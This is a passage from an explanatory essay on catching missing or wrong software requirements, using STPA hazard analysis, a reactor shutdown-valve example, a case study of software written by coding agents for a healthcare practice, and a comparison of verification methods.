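Hazard analysis looks for missing requirements by asking specific questions. *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) calls the method STPA. A team first decides which accidents to prevent and diagrams what controls the process and what information each controller receives. The team then asks how each command could become dangerous and looks for causes.

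The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* show the form of an answer with a train operator who gives the command to open the doors while the train is moving. Because the answer names both a command and a situation, engineers can turn it into a formal requirement that a computer can check. STPA considers four ways for a command to be dangerous, which for the reactor might give:

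| How the command could be dangerous | Example with the shutdown valve |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come when needed | A faulty sensor returns NaN and the valve stays open |
| It comes when it shouldn't | Needless shutdowns lead staff to inhibit the trip |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The valve closes at 120 °C, and the vessel overheats during the next 8 seconds |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The valve reopens when the reading falls to 109 °C |

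The last row reveals a fault that none of the earlier tests could have shown, because each used a single reading. The shutdown function has no memory, so the valve will reopen as soon as the reading drops below the threshold unless other equipment holds it closed.

The slides also list possible causes, including inaccurate measurements, late feedback and delayed operation. A team that works through the list has to ask how long the valve takes to act, and if nobody knows, the team learns that it has to measure the delay.

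Leveson tested STPA on TCAS II and compared the result with a high-quality analysis that the research organisation MITRE had made for the FAA using an older method. She judged the STPA analysis more complete. This finding is encouraging, but it comes from only one system, and Leveson invented STPA.

The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS shows why a controller's assumptions about its surroundings need checking. Some early versions assumed that an approaching aircraft would keep climbing or descending at the same rate, so if two aircraft were about to level off 1,000 feet apart, TCAS could instruct them to cross each other's altitude. The FAA required a corrected version by the end of 1994.

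### Monitors that watched the wrong thing

Some false assumptions show up only in use, so teams also monitor running software. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice where coding agents wrote the software under the direction of an operator with no formal training in software engineering. The software handled operations such as scheduling, payroll and support for note-taking, but did not treat patients. The researchers interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records.

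The operator could try a page before release and see whether it worked, but she could not see whether a backup was usable. She relied on monitors for that, and several of them were misleading:

- Backup monitors checked that certain steps had happened, not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If ten of 100 checks never ran and the other 90 passed, such a report would show 100%.
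- One monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

The operator had learned not to trust a test just because it passed. She had agents deliberately recreate failures to see whether the checks detected them, an approach similar to mutation testing. The checks also covered 69 of 84 items that the researchers later drew from outside security lists and rules. This suggests that someone without training can build fairly broad checks, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure. The study has no comparison group, and the operator was judging a system she had helped to create.

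A reactor monitor that only confirmed that the software had sent the command to close the valve would repeat the backup monitors' mistake. A better monitor would also record how hot the contents became afterwards. Suppose the sensor is accurate and a batch heats at 1.5 °C per second, peaking at 122 °C with the old valve and 125 °C with the slower one. By comparing these peaks, an engineer could discover the longer delay while the vessel was still below its limit. But monitoring would be a poor way to discover that the threshold had been wrongly set to 120 °C, because the same batch would reach 132 °C even with the old valve, which is over the limit.

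### Models that ask questions

A model could collect missing reasons before anyone writes the code, by interviewing an engineer or asking where a number came from. There is little evidence that models do this well. In FORGE, the last of five prompts instructs the model to review its own work and report ambiguities and any default values it invented. This prompt should reveal values such as Nguyen's 0.27. However, Wei and colleagues evaluated the pipeline as a whole and did not measure how many invented values the model reported or whether it missed any.

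The prompt also covers only values that the model introduced, so it would not cover a 120 °C threshold stated in the requirements. To catch an error in that threshold, the model would have to check a number given to it as settled, which the reviewers that accepted the wrong fuel reserve did not do. Still, using the prompt takes little effort, and at GKN Aerospace just trying to automate a task revealed steps missing from the written procedure.

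### Cost, reach and the order of work

The methods differ in which of the reactor's two problems they would reveal:

| Method | The specification says 120 °C | A new valve extends the heating to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the code against its specification | no | no |
| Simulation of the reactor | yes | only after someone updates the simulation |
| Credential with an automatic calculation | yes | only after someone updates the entry |
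| Hazard analysis | probably, if the team asks about late shutdowns | only if the team repeats it after the change |
| Monitoring of peak temperatures | perhaps only after the vessel overheats | yes, after a trip or two |

The best evidence on cost is for proof, which agents have made much cheaper, but proof helps least when a threshold is wrong. The other methods depend on engineers who know the plant, and none of the studies measured how much of those engineers' time a simulation or hazard analysis would take for a system like the reactor. Shaw wants a catalogue that describes each technique's cost, coverage and rigour, so that a team can work out how much confidence it can get within its budget. She regards this as an open problem.

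*The Specification as Quality Gate* proposes that a team first write executable specifications, then run automatic checks against them, and use AI reviewers only for the structural and architectural problems that specifications can't express. A team working on safety-relevant software could give those problems to human experts instead. The experts would then not have to check by hand what a computer can check better. Haeri and Ghelichi's results support starting with explicit rules.

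A specification that sets a reactor's temperature limit at 120 °C is executable even if that limit is wrong. Someone who knows the reactor therefore has to help write the specification and explain its numbers, and then review whatever the checks can't cover. Standards such as DO-178C already require part of this, since each derived requirement must come with a reason.

Combining several methods helps less if they rely on the same figure. If a simulation and a credential both use 8 seconds as the valve's timing, they will still match after a new valve makes that figure wrong. Someone has to time the new valve on the plant to discover the error, preferably during a trial shutdown at a safe temperature.
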